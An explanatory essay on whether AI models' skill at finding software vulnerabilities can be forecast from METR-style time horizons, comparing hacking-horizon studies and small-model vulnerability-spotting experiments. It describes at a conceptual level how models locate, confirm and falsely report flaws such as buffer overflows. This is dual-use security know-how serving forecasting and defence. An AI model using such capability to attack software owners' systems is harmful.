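# Does AI skill at finding software vulnerabilities grow with the length of tasks AI can complete?

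## Time horizons, vulnerabilities and what it means for one to track the other

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make a program do something its owner does not want. AI models now find such flaws in real software, and over the same few years they have become able to complete longer software tasks. Researchers measure this second ability by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model is predicted to succeed with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. The time horizons of the best models have grown exponentially since 2019. If skill at finding vulnerabilities grows along with time horizons, forecasters could use the growth in time horizons to predict it.

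Such a shortcut would be valuable because vulnerability discovery is hard to measure directly. Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so nobody can calculate what share of them a model has found. Finders usually keep a flaw private until the software's maintainers have fixed it, so public counts lag behind discoveries. The counts also rise when more people look for flaws, even if models haven't improved. Once a flaw is published, it is no longer a fair test, because later models may have been trained on descriptions of it. Time horizons are easier to measure. METR, the Berkeley research non-profit that introduced the metric, runs each new model it tests on a standing set of tasks, and this can take as little as a week or two.

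Forecasters already extrapolate the horizon trend, with mixed success. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that a little under two doublings a year would bring it to somewhat less than 20 hours by December, then raised the forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Within two months METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Anyone who uses time horizons to predict skill at finding vulnerabilities takes on both this kind of error and the error in the link between the two.

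### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a task's length by how long it takes humans to complete. They assembled 170 tasks, ranging from a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, made over 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Where no usable timing existed, the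 researchers estimated the length themselves. METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks.

Then the models attempt the same tasks. A language model by itself only produces text, so the researchers put it inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools such as a command line, splits up the work and checks the results. They also set a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, which serves as a rough measure of the computing spent. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every run a success or a failure. For each model they then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time:

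$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, and *h* and *β* are parameters fitted separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how sharply *p* falls as tasks get longer.

An invented model shows how this works. Suppose it attempts five tasks, eight times each:

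| Human time for the task | Successful runs out of 8 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 7 | 88% |
| 40 minutes | 6 | 75% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 50% |
| 6 hours | 2 | 25% |
| 14 hours | 1 | 13% |

With natural logarithms, a curve with *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1 fits these results almost perfectly. Its 50% horizon is two hours. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of *h* × 4^(−1/*β*), or 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. This corresponds to *β* between roughly 0.8 and 1.

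Real results are less uniform than the invented ones, though. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of its measurements, lists a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore reflects both luck on a given task and which tasks suit the model, so it is a poor guide to any single task, including finding one particular flaw.

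A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, in the hours humans need for them, rather than how long the model works on its own. Models that succeed are typically several times faster than the humans were, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 15 minutes. Another model might run all night without succeeding and have a horizon of only ten minutes. Models can also complete some tasks longer than their horizon. For example, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the original study and succeeded at several tasks that take humans more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* incorrectly describes the horizon in one place as the longest task a model has completed, before giving the correct procedure.

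How long a task takes also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. METR's task lengths are closer to what a contractor would need, meaning a capable person who is new to the code. That suits security work fairly well, since many people who look for vulnerabilities are outsiders to the software they examine.

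Human completion time allows comparison between very different tasks, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls it a common currency. But tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI models. Models fail at some things people do at a glance and quickly finish others that would take people an extremely long time. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A horizon measured mostly on software engineering may therefore differ from one for hacking, which researchers have measured separately.

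METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. In the original fit, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025. On the enlarged suite, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates enter only at this last step, so the way METR computes individual horizons doesn't force them to grow exponentially.

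### The stages of vulnerability work

"Finding a vulnerability" covers several different jobs. For example, a public library's lending program might set aside space for 32 characters to hold a borrower's name, then copy in any name without checking its length. The missing check is the vulnerability, because a 40-character name would spill into the neighbouring memory, where the program stores the due date of a loan.

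The first step is deciding where to look. The lending program may have half a million lines of code, most of them irrelevant, so an experienced analyst will start with the parts that accept data from outside. Code-reading breadth is how much of the code is then read closely enough to reveal a flaw, whether one reader does the work or a thousand copies of a model share it.

The next step is spotting the flaw, which may take a minute once the right line is on the screen. The analyst sees that the program copies a name into a space of limited size without checking its length first. This is only a suspicion, because another part of the program may already cut every name to 32 characters before it gets this far. In that case the report would be a false positive, a reported vulnerability that is not real. To confirm the flaw, the analyst traces the path a name takes through the program, or enters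 a long name in a test copy and checks the due date. For the forecasting question, discovery means both finding a vulnerability and showing that it is real.

Severity has to be judged separately, and it depends on how libraries use the program, which the code may not show. The flaw is more serious if anyone on the internet can submit a name than if only a librarian at the desk can. The repair may be one added line, but the maintainers still have to look for the same mistake elsewhere, make sure that people with long names can still borrow books, and get the new version to every library. Many such flaws receive a CVE, a number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Until the maintainers learn of the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because they have had no days to fix it.

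Building an exploit, a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities, is a further task. Someone who can garble a due date still has much more work to do to control the library's computer, and many confirmed vulnerabilities never become exploits. A defender can fix a vulnerability without anyone building an exploit for it.

These stages differ in how easily a machine can check the result, which could matter for any link with time horizons. A test can automatically confirm that the due date changed, but no simple test shows that an analyst picked the best part of the program to read or rated the flaw correctly. METR's tasks have mostly been ones a machine can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, reports METR's latest measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon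 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these add far longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Designing an evaluation differs from deciding where in a program to look for flaws, but a forecaster should be slow to assume that a time horizon measured on checkable tasks applies equally to every stage.

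The usual tests of hacking skill also cover different parts of the work. A capture-the-flag task is a staged exercise in which the player must retrieve a hidden string. Someone has usually planted the flaw, and the player knows that there is something to find. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model must attack through many linked steps, which may involve little or no searching for new flaws. Finding zero-days in real software requires searching code that may contain no flaws, but the number found also depends on how much effort people put in. A time horizon could therefore track one of these measures but not another.

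### Four senses of "track"

The claim that vulnerability discovery tracks the time horizon can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

In the loosest sense, skill at finding vulnerabilities tracks time horizon if both rise over time. Most measures of AI ability have risen since 2019, so this test is easy to meet, and a forecaster can learn little from it beyond the direction of change.

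A stricter claim is that time horizons and skill at finding vulnerabilities double at the same rate. The horizon's doubling time is more robust than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human times in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure of AI ability has steps of equal size. Two curves could therefore share a doubling time only because of their units, even if a doubling represents a much larger advance in one than in the other.

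Forecasting vulnerability discoveries from time horizons also doesn't require the two to grow at the same rate. Suppose the number of vulnerabilities a model finds in a fixed test, *V*, grows as a power of its horizon, *V* ∝ *h*^*k*. The doubling time of *V* is then the doubling time of *h* divided by *k*. If *k* is one half and the horizon doubles every four months, *V* doubles every eight months. A forecaster can still predict *V* from *h* as long as *k* stays constant.

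"Track" can also mean that models rank in the same order by time horizon as by skill at finding vulnerabilities, whatever their release dates. A list of models from 2023 to 2026 will show good agreement between almost any pair of tests, because the new models beat the old ones at nearly everything. Comparing models released within a few months of each other is a harder and more informative test, but that is also where horizons help least. In its note on limitations, METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and warns against reading anything into gaps of 10% or 20% between leading models. If two models with similar horizons rank in the opposite order on a hacking test, the cause may just be noise in the horizon estimates.

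Tracking gives warning only if time horizons predict discoveries in advance. To test this, someone would take the horizon data available on a certain day, forecast what models will find by a later day, and check the result. The forecast succeeds only if it beats simpler methods, such as extending the past record of discoveries or using a general score of AI ability. Timing also matters, because METR sometimes publishes a horizon well after a model's release, when the model may already have been used on real code. In such cases the warning has to come from an extrapolated trend, with the hazards that Cotra ran into.

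Much of the apparent evidence for tracking comes from comparing two rising curves, and it is weaker than it looks. Suppose the horizon doubles every *a* months and discoveries double every *b* months, for unrelated reasons. After *m* months, the base-2 logarithm of the horizon has grown by *m*/*a* and that of discoveries by *m*/*b*. Plotting the second logarithm against the first therefore gives a straight line with slope *a*/*b*. The membership of a chess website that doubled every ten months would also give a straight line when plotted this way against the time horizon. A better test is whether a model whose horizon is unusually long for its release date also finds unusually many vulnerabilities for that date.

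Even if skill at finding vulnerabilities grows with time horizon, the cause would remain unclear, because larger training runs and better training data could raise both. Nguyen and Fithian's work hints at this. They used each model's results on METR's tasks to estimate an ability score, without converting it into human hours. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. The horizon may therefore be a general measure of ability expressed in units of time.

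Time horizon can help forecast skill at finding vulnerabilities without causing it, just as a barometer helps forecast storms. But the forecast becomes less reliable when something changes one quantity and not the other. According to METR's note on limitations, developers can train models on tasks that a program scores automatically. This might lengthen time horizons with less effect on the ability to find vulnerabilities. Or if a security team ran the same model on ten times as much code, it would probably find more vulnerabilities, but the model's time horizon would not change.

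There are three competing views of what would happen in cases like these. The first is that finding a serious vulnerability takes a long chain of connected work, much like METR's longer tasks, so discovery improves as models become able to complete longer chains. The second is that discovery depends mainly on how much code models read closely, and that the length of any single task matters little. The third is that general ability and money spent on computing improve both discovery and the time horizon.

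## The view that discovery follows task length

The case for forecasting vulnerability discovery from time horizons begins with how long the work takes people. Hacking contests give some idea, because organisers record when each team solves a problem. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) describes a problem that took the fastest team about seven and a half hours, and the hardest in the same collection took 25 hours. Work on real software can also be slow. The main task in *CyberGym*, a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities, is to write a test that triggers a flaw, given the program's code and a description of the flaw. Even with the description, experts need about three to six and a half hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of a 2026 study that used some of these tasks.

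The next premise is that these hours form one connected piece of work. In the library program, an analyst might suspect that long names overflow their space, then discover that the web form cuts every name to 32 characters. The analyst might next guess that records imported from another library skip the form, build such a record, and see nothing happen. The analyst then has to work out whether the idea was wrong or only the test. Each attempt makes sense only given the earlier ones. METR similarly describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

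In a long chain of dependent steps, small error rates matter a great deal. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests that where human time predicts difficulty well, the chance of completing a task may be the product of the chances of completing its steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *q*, it completes a chain of *n* steps with probability

$$P = q^n$$

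A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138. If an expert needs five minutes for each step, halving the model's error rate therefore lengthens its 50% time horizon from just under six hours to 11.5 hours.

The same improvement should produce more discoveries, especially of deeply hidden flaws. The model's chance of success rises from 37% to 61% for a flaw that takes 100 steps to find and confirm, and from 2% to 13% for one that takes 400 steps. These figures assume that the model never recovers from a mistake, which is too pessimistic, but the general pattern doesn't depend on that assumption.

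The argument also assumes that many undiscovered flaws take a long chain of steps to confirm. If most of them instead take only ten steps but sit in code that nobody has read, a longer time horizon would raise the model's chance of success on each only from 90% to 95%, and would add few discoveries.

### Time horizons measured on hacking tasks

The main evidence for this view comes from studies that apply METR's method to hacking. Peters, a software engineer, published one in July 2025 as a hobby project. Its tasks came from five benchmarks and would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. The shortest involved supplying a terminal command or a missing part of one, and the longer ones were capture-the-flag tasks. For the hardest benchmark, CyBench, Peters mostly measured task length by the time until the first team submitted a solution in the original contest. Peters estimated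 the other times, largely with an AI model's help. Each tested model had one attempt per task, and on the capture-the-flag tasks it could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times.

Peters found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every five months and that the best models of mid-2025 had reached six minutes, around a tenth of METR's figure for software tasks. The time a task takes humans predicted the models' success fairly well. However, the small model o4-mini slightly outperformed the larger o3, which OpenAI released at the same time. Peters attributed this to chance, since the difference came from a few tasks attempted once each. One reader replied that small models often do well on technical tests because developers can train them by trial and error more cheaply. Either way, the study can't reliably rank models released close together.

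The project led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that published a larger study in 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes its main results. The study used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks: Peters's five plus CyberGym and CVE-Bench, which is also based on real vulnerabilities. Ten security professionals helped calibrate the human times. According to Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, a grant page on which Peters reported the results, the published work cost about $70,000, including roughly $10,000 for the participating experts.

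With a budget of two million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months among models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months among those released since 2024. The two newest leading models were above both trend lines. Lyptus estimated that GLM-5, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models.

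The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has its own suite of hacking tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the 50% horizon grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It gives a doubling time of roughly eight months as an upper bound, so progress may have been faster. Experts estimated how long the tasks would take humans.

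In February 2026 AISI lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. This figure, from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, is for an 80% horizon, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold. At these settings, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. By the time of this estimate, AISI had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks. Leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but two later models went well beyond the trend. Estimates of the longest horizons rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

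### Why the horizons range from minutes to hours

The best models Peters tested had a horizon of six minutes, while Lyptus found about three hours for models released roughly eight months later. That is a difference of five doublings, but at one doubling every five or six months, fewer than two would occur in eight months. Most of the gap therefore comes from how the two studies measured the horizons.

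The studies share five benchmarks but give them very different human times:

| Benchmark | Human times in Peters | Human times in Lyptus's study |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (terminal commands) | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash (terminal commands) | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' contest) | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
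| NYU CTF (university contest) | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| CyBench (professional contests) | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

The Lyptus column comes from the unsigned summary. Lyptus used fewer tasks overall, so it may have picked different ones from each benchmark, but whatever the reason, the difference in times has a large effect on the horizon. A model that can only just solve an InterCode-CTF task in the middle of the range, measured on a logarithmic scale, would have a horizon of a little over a minute by Peters's times and about 14 minutes by Lyptus's.

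Peters's times are short partly because the first team to solve a contest problem is the fastest of many, and its members may work in parallel. A reader pointed this out, and Peters agreed. Since the contest times were also the main reference for estimating other tasks, Peters thought they might explain much of the gap with METR, whose contractors are skilled but weren't selected for being the fastest. Peters's models also had only one attempt and a tight limit on tool use.

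AISI's 16 minutes and Lyptus's 3.2 hours are easier to reconcile, though they look almost as far apart. AISI's figure is an 80% horizon, while Lyptus's is a 50% horizon. If 50% horizons are about five times as long as 80% horizons for hacking, as they are on METR's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 80 minutes on AISI's tasks. At AISI's doubling time, that horizon would have grown to around two and a half hours by the time Claude Opus 4.6 came out, a little over four months later. That is close to Lyptus's figure, given how imprecise these estimates are.

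The same model's horizon for hacking may still differ from its horizon for software work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its original suite, one and a half times the 80 minutes implied by AISI's result. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimate of about 12 hours is nearly four times Lyptus's. Some of the difference reflects limits on computing. METR gives models enough computing for their performance to level off, while Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours with ten million tokens. A forecaster therefore can't infer a hacking horizon directly from a 12-hour software horizon, and would still need to work out what either implies for vulnerability discovery.

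### How closely the doubling times match

Supporters of this view can set such differences aside, because one horizon can still predict the other if the gap between them is constant. If experts in one study take three times as long as those in another, every horizon in that study is three times as long, but the doubling time is the same. Only the growth rates have to match, and AISI's estimates of them seem very close. It estimates that METR's 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, compared with 4.7 months for its own hacking tasks.

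The match is less impressive when all the studies are compared over similar periods:

| Models released | Doubling time on hacking tasks | Doubling time on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Peters: about 5 months; Lyptus: 9.8 months | 6.5 months |
| Since 2024 | Lyptus: 5.7 months | 2.9 months |
| Since late 2024, at 80% reliability | AISI: 4.7 months | 4.2 months |

Peters's trend starts in 2019, and the comparable Lyptus figure is 9.8 months, almost twice Peters's five months. Lyptus's 5.7-month figure is closer but covers a different period, so it does not replicate Peters's result.

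Much of this disagreement comes from the oldest models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus gave OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, a horizon of 30 seconds. Extending Peters's trend backwards from six minutes in mid-2025 gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a tenth of a second, shorter than any task in the set. Peters had also given the oldest models an automatic zero on every capture-the-flag task. That was probably a fair guess, but it means part of the early trend was not measured.

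These differences matter for forecasting. In Lyptus's figures since 2024, each doubling of METR's horizon came with about half a doubling of the hacking horizon, compared with nine-tenths of a doubling in AISI's figures and about 1.3 doublings in Peters's. If METR's horizon grew eightfold, the hacking horizon would grow about threefold at the lowest of these ratios and fifteenfold at the highest. The useful relationship described earlier, in which one quantity grows as a fixed power of the other, requires a roughly constant ratio, which these studies haven't established.

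The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time. When METR enlarged its suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the two analyses covered mostly the same models. METR attributes the change to a slightly different distribution of task difficulty. The change is proportionally larger than the difference between AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months and the 4.2 months it gives for METR's tasks. A different selection of tasks could create or erase a gap that small, so the gap is weak evidence either way.

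*How to game the METR plot* reconstructs METR's upward trend from each model's overall score, without considering which tasks the model solved. One reader added that if task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the overall score almost determines the horizon. Peters's tasks span about 17.5 doublings of human time and Lyptus's about 12. If the tasks were evenly spread and a model's score rose by two percentage points a month on both tests, the horizon would double every 2.9 months on Peters's range and every 4.1 months on Lyptus's. Two tests can therefore show different doubling times for the same rise in scores, or the same doubling time for different rises.

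The two kinds of suite also overlap, since METR's includes cybersecurity tasks alongside software engineering and machine learning. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, and finds that most of the candidate tasks of about that length are capture-the-flag exercises or machine-learning work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but on none of the six that take two to four hours, most of which were capture-the-flag tasks. These failures lowered its horizon to 59 minutes.

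METR's horizon therefore partly measured hacking skill in the range where the best models of 2025 were improving. Training a model on capture-the-flag tasks would probably raise both its hacking horizon and its METR horizon, even if the model got no better at sustaining long work in general. Refitting METR's public data without the cybersecurity tasks would give a cleaner comparison.

Lyptus, AISI and METR all find faster growth in recent years than over longer periods, which favours a real connection between the two trends. Coincidence is a less likely explanation if both trends sped up at about the same time than if both grew steadily. AISI dates its faster trend to the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This change could have made models better at long chains of work, as the view predicts, but it could also have improved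 many separate abilities at once.

### How much discovery the hacking tasks involve

Even if hacking horizons matched software horizons perfectly, that wouldn't show that discovery follows task length, because most of the hacking tasks don't require searching real software for an unknown flaw. AISI says its suite covers vulnerability research and exploitation, web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code). A model could lengthen its horizon on a suite like this by getting better at cryptography alone.

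The kind of task in Lyptus's mixture also changes with length. Tasks that take a few seconds are terminal commands, and those that take around half an hour are mostly contest problems. According to the unsigned summary, the tasks based on real vulnerabilities all take between about two and a half and six and a half hours. A model whose horizon grows from one minute to three hours has therefore moved to a different kind of work as well as to longer tasks, so the curve can't show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

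The tasks closest to real vulnerability work also leave out much of the search for flaws. CyberGym usually gives the model a description of the flaw, so it mainly tests whether the model can show that a known flaw is real. CVE-Bench, according to the same summary, involves reproducing vulnerabilities already in the public catalogue. Like capture-the-flag tasks, where the player knows that a flaw exists, these tests measure skill at confirming and exploiting flaws more than skill at choosing where to look.

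A direct test of the view would fit a time horizon to discovery tasks alone. Researchers could give experts and models the same real programs without describing the flaws, record how long the experts took to find and confirm each flaw, and check whether the models did worse on the flaws that took experts longer. The headline results from Peters, Lyptus and AISI instead pool several kinds of hacking into a single horizon.

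Measuring the human time for such a test would be difficult because many expert searches find nothing. Kwa and colleagues calculated task lengths from only the 286 successful attempts out of about 460. Using that method on a discovery task could give a misleadingly short time. If five experts each search a program for eight hours and only one finds the flaw, right at the end, the successful attempt took eight hours but the group spent 40. For one benchmark in its comparison of domains, METR divided the human time by the human success rate, which would give 40 hours here. A model's horizon for discovery could therefore depend greatly on which figure a researcher used.

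Some evidence also suggests that AI can do useful vulnerability work without succeeding at the longest tasks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.3 Codex could ease bottlenecks in vulnerability research by helping skilled people with narrow subtasks, although it completed none of the long attack scenarios in one of the company's tests. This fits a weaker version of the view, in which discovery requires chains of work lasting a few hours but gains little from much longer ones.

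### What other domains imply

METR's July 2025 comparison of domains helps show how surprising a match between hacking and software should be. METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, using human completion times and published model scores. None of the benchmarks was dedicated to hacking, and METR listed CVE-Bench only as possible future work. The leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and software tasks, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months.

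The recent hacking estimates from Lyptus and AISI fall within that range, but so would those for many subjects with no special connection to hacking. Progress on one mathematics contest doubled about every three months, which does not show that vulnerability discovery depends on contest mathematics. Peters attributes the similarity between the hacking and software trends to causes they probably share, such as larger scale, better algorithms and more computing when models are used.

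Growth rates don't always match, either. Tesla's self-driving system improved at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. AI's use of visual computer interfaces improved about as fast as its software work, but it started so much lower that it was about two years behind. A forecast based only on the software trend would have been badly wrong about the speed of progress in self-driving and the level reached in computer use. METR also warns that benchmarks may overrepresent areas where AI is about to improve, which could make progress in different domains look more alike than it is.

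Video understanding raises a more basic problem for the view. On one benchmark, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes long and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Such a small drop would imply a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR concluded that video length was too weakly related to difficulty for a time horizon to be meaningful. Its researchers suspected that questions about long videos need about as many reasoning steps as questions about short ones. A person can also answer in less time than the video lasts by skipping through it.

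The size of a program may be misleading in the same way. If the library program had five million lines instead of half a million, the missing length check would be no harder to understand, but an expert would probably take longer to find it because there would be more code to search. If the extra searching doesn't require a longer chain of reasoning, a model with a one-hour horizon may be able to do a task that takes a person a week, provided it reads the right part of the code.

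## The view that discovery follows how much code is read

If a model only has to reach the right part of the code to find a vulnerability, discovery should depend on how much code models read. Stanislav Fort has made the fullest case for this view. He is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so he has a commercial interest in showing that the system around a model matters more than the model.

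In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners. It reported that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Fort replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models can already recognise many such flaws when they are looking at the right code. On this account, discovery is limited by how much code the models read and by the system that directs the reading and throws out false reports. Many adequate models searching everywhere will therefore find more than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look. Fort confines the claim to discovery and accepts that building exploits may need a stronger model. Fort also described finding zero-days as "more like search than an IQ test" in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, published two months later.

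A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Suppose a program contains *N* vulnerabilities. Let *c* be the share of them that lie in code the system reads closely, and *p* the share of those that it spots and confirms. The number it finds is then

$$V = N\,c\,p$$

In a program with 100 flaws, a cheap model that reads all the code and spots 30% of the flaws finds 30. A strong model that spots 90% of the flaws in the code it reads, but can afford to read only a tenth of the program, finds nine if the flaws are evenly spread. If it chooses a tenth that contains half the flaws, it finds 45. Fort's argument is therefore strongest if strong models are expensive and bad at guessing where to look, and if cheap models aren't too far behind at recognising flaws. A longer time horizon would help mainly by raising *p* on difficult flaws, whereas a fall in the price of reading would raise *c* even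 if no model's horizon changed.

### Small models and isolated functions

Fort's first experiments measured *p* under favourable conditions. They used two flaws that Anthropic had publicised, both in free operating systems. Fort extracted the function containing each flaw (a function is a named block of code that does one job) and sent it to eight models. Each model assessed the code in a single request, without using tools or running anything.

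The 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD is the same mistake as the one in the library program, but in a more dangerous place. The vulnerable function copies credentials that arrive over the network into a space with 96 bytes left, without checking their length. All eight models found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, or piece of text, and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

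The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD is subtler. Network software numbers the data it sends, and the numbers return to zero after reaching their maximum. When two of them are far enough apart, the program's comparisons can contradict each other. To find the flaw, a model had to detect this and trace the chain of consequences through several more lines. Only GPT-OSS-120B, which uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, recovered the whole chain. Kimi K2, another open-weight model, recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B correctly rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw but assessed the OpenBSD code as robust.

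The rankings changed again on a third test, a short Java program that looks vulnerable but is safe. GPT-OSS-20B passed, while GPT-OSS-120B and many much larger models failed. Fort concludes that no model is consistently the best for security work. If so, no single score, including the time horizon, could reliably rank models by their skill at spotting flaws. But there were only three tests, and models often had only one attempt at each, so some of the changes in ranking are probably due to chance.

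Fort's prompts also helped the models by telling them that the length of the FreeBSD credentials came from the network and suggesting that they consider wraparound in the OpenBSD code. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the same models would do in a fully autonomous scan.

### The retest on patched code

Two days after publication, Fort added a retest. A reader, Chase Brower, had given GPT-OSS-20B the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then gave both versions to a group of models, three times each. The six models that completed every run found the flaw in the original every time, but they also reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired function. GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong in all three runs on the repaired function, and only GPT-OSS-120B was right in all three. The most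 common mistake was to argue that a negative length could pass the new check, although the program stores the length as a number that can't be negative.

This weakens the eight-out-of-eight result. A model that reports a flaw in both versions may be reacting to risky-looking copying rather than to the missing check, though most of the eight also correctly calculated how much space was left. The problem also occurs with other code. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models and found that fewer than 30% of responses reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and the patched version of the same code.

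False positives become more of a problem as models read more code, because most code contains no vulnerability. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions and 20 of them are flawed. A model that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 1,000 false reports, so 98% of its reports are wrong. Reading a second program of the same size with the same number of flaws doubles both the real and the false reports, but the people who check them have no more time. Extending the search to less promising code also raises the share of false reports, since another 100,000 functions with only two flaws would add about 1,000 false reports and at most two real ones.

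However, Fort's 12 wrong answers out of 18 shouldn't be applied to ordinary code, because a repaired function differs from the flawed one by only a line or two, which makes it about the hardest kind of safe code to recognize as safe. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for a small open-weight model that scores functions by how suspicious they look. It scored vulnerable functions above harmless ones 73% of the time, but above patched ones only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even so, a scanner that reads everything needs a false-positive rate far below 1%, and a single request to a small model is unlikely to achieve that. Fort likewise treats the retest as a reason to build a system that checks the model's reports.

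### How much of the search isolation removes

The main objection to the April experiments is that someone had already done most of the searching. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files, and Fort gave the models one function from one of them. Choosing the function in advance set *c* to 1, so the experiment measured only *p*. Fort replies that a well-designed system narrows the code down in this way before asking a model to judge it. He points out that Anthropic's method also ranked files by how likely they seemed to contain vulnerabilities, then ran many copies of Mythos on different files.

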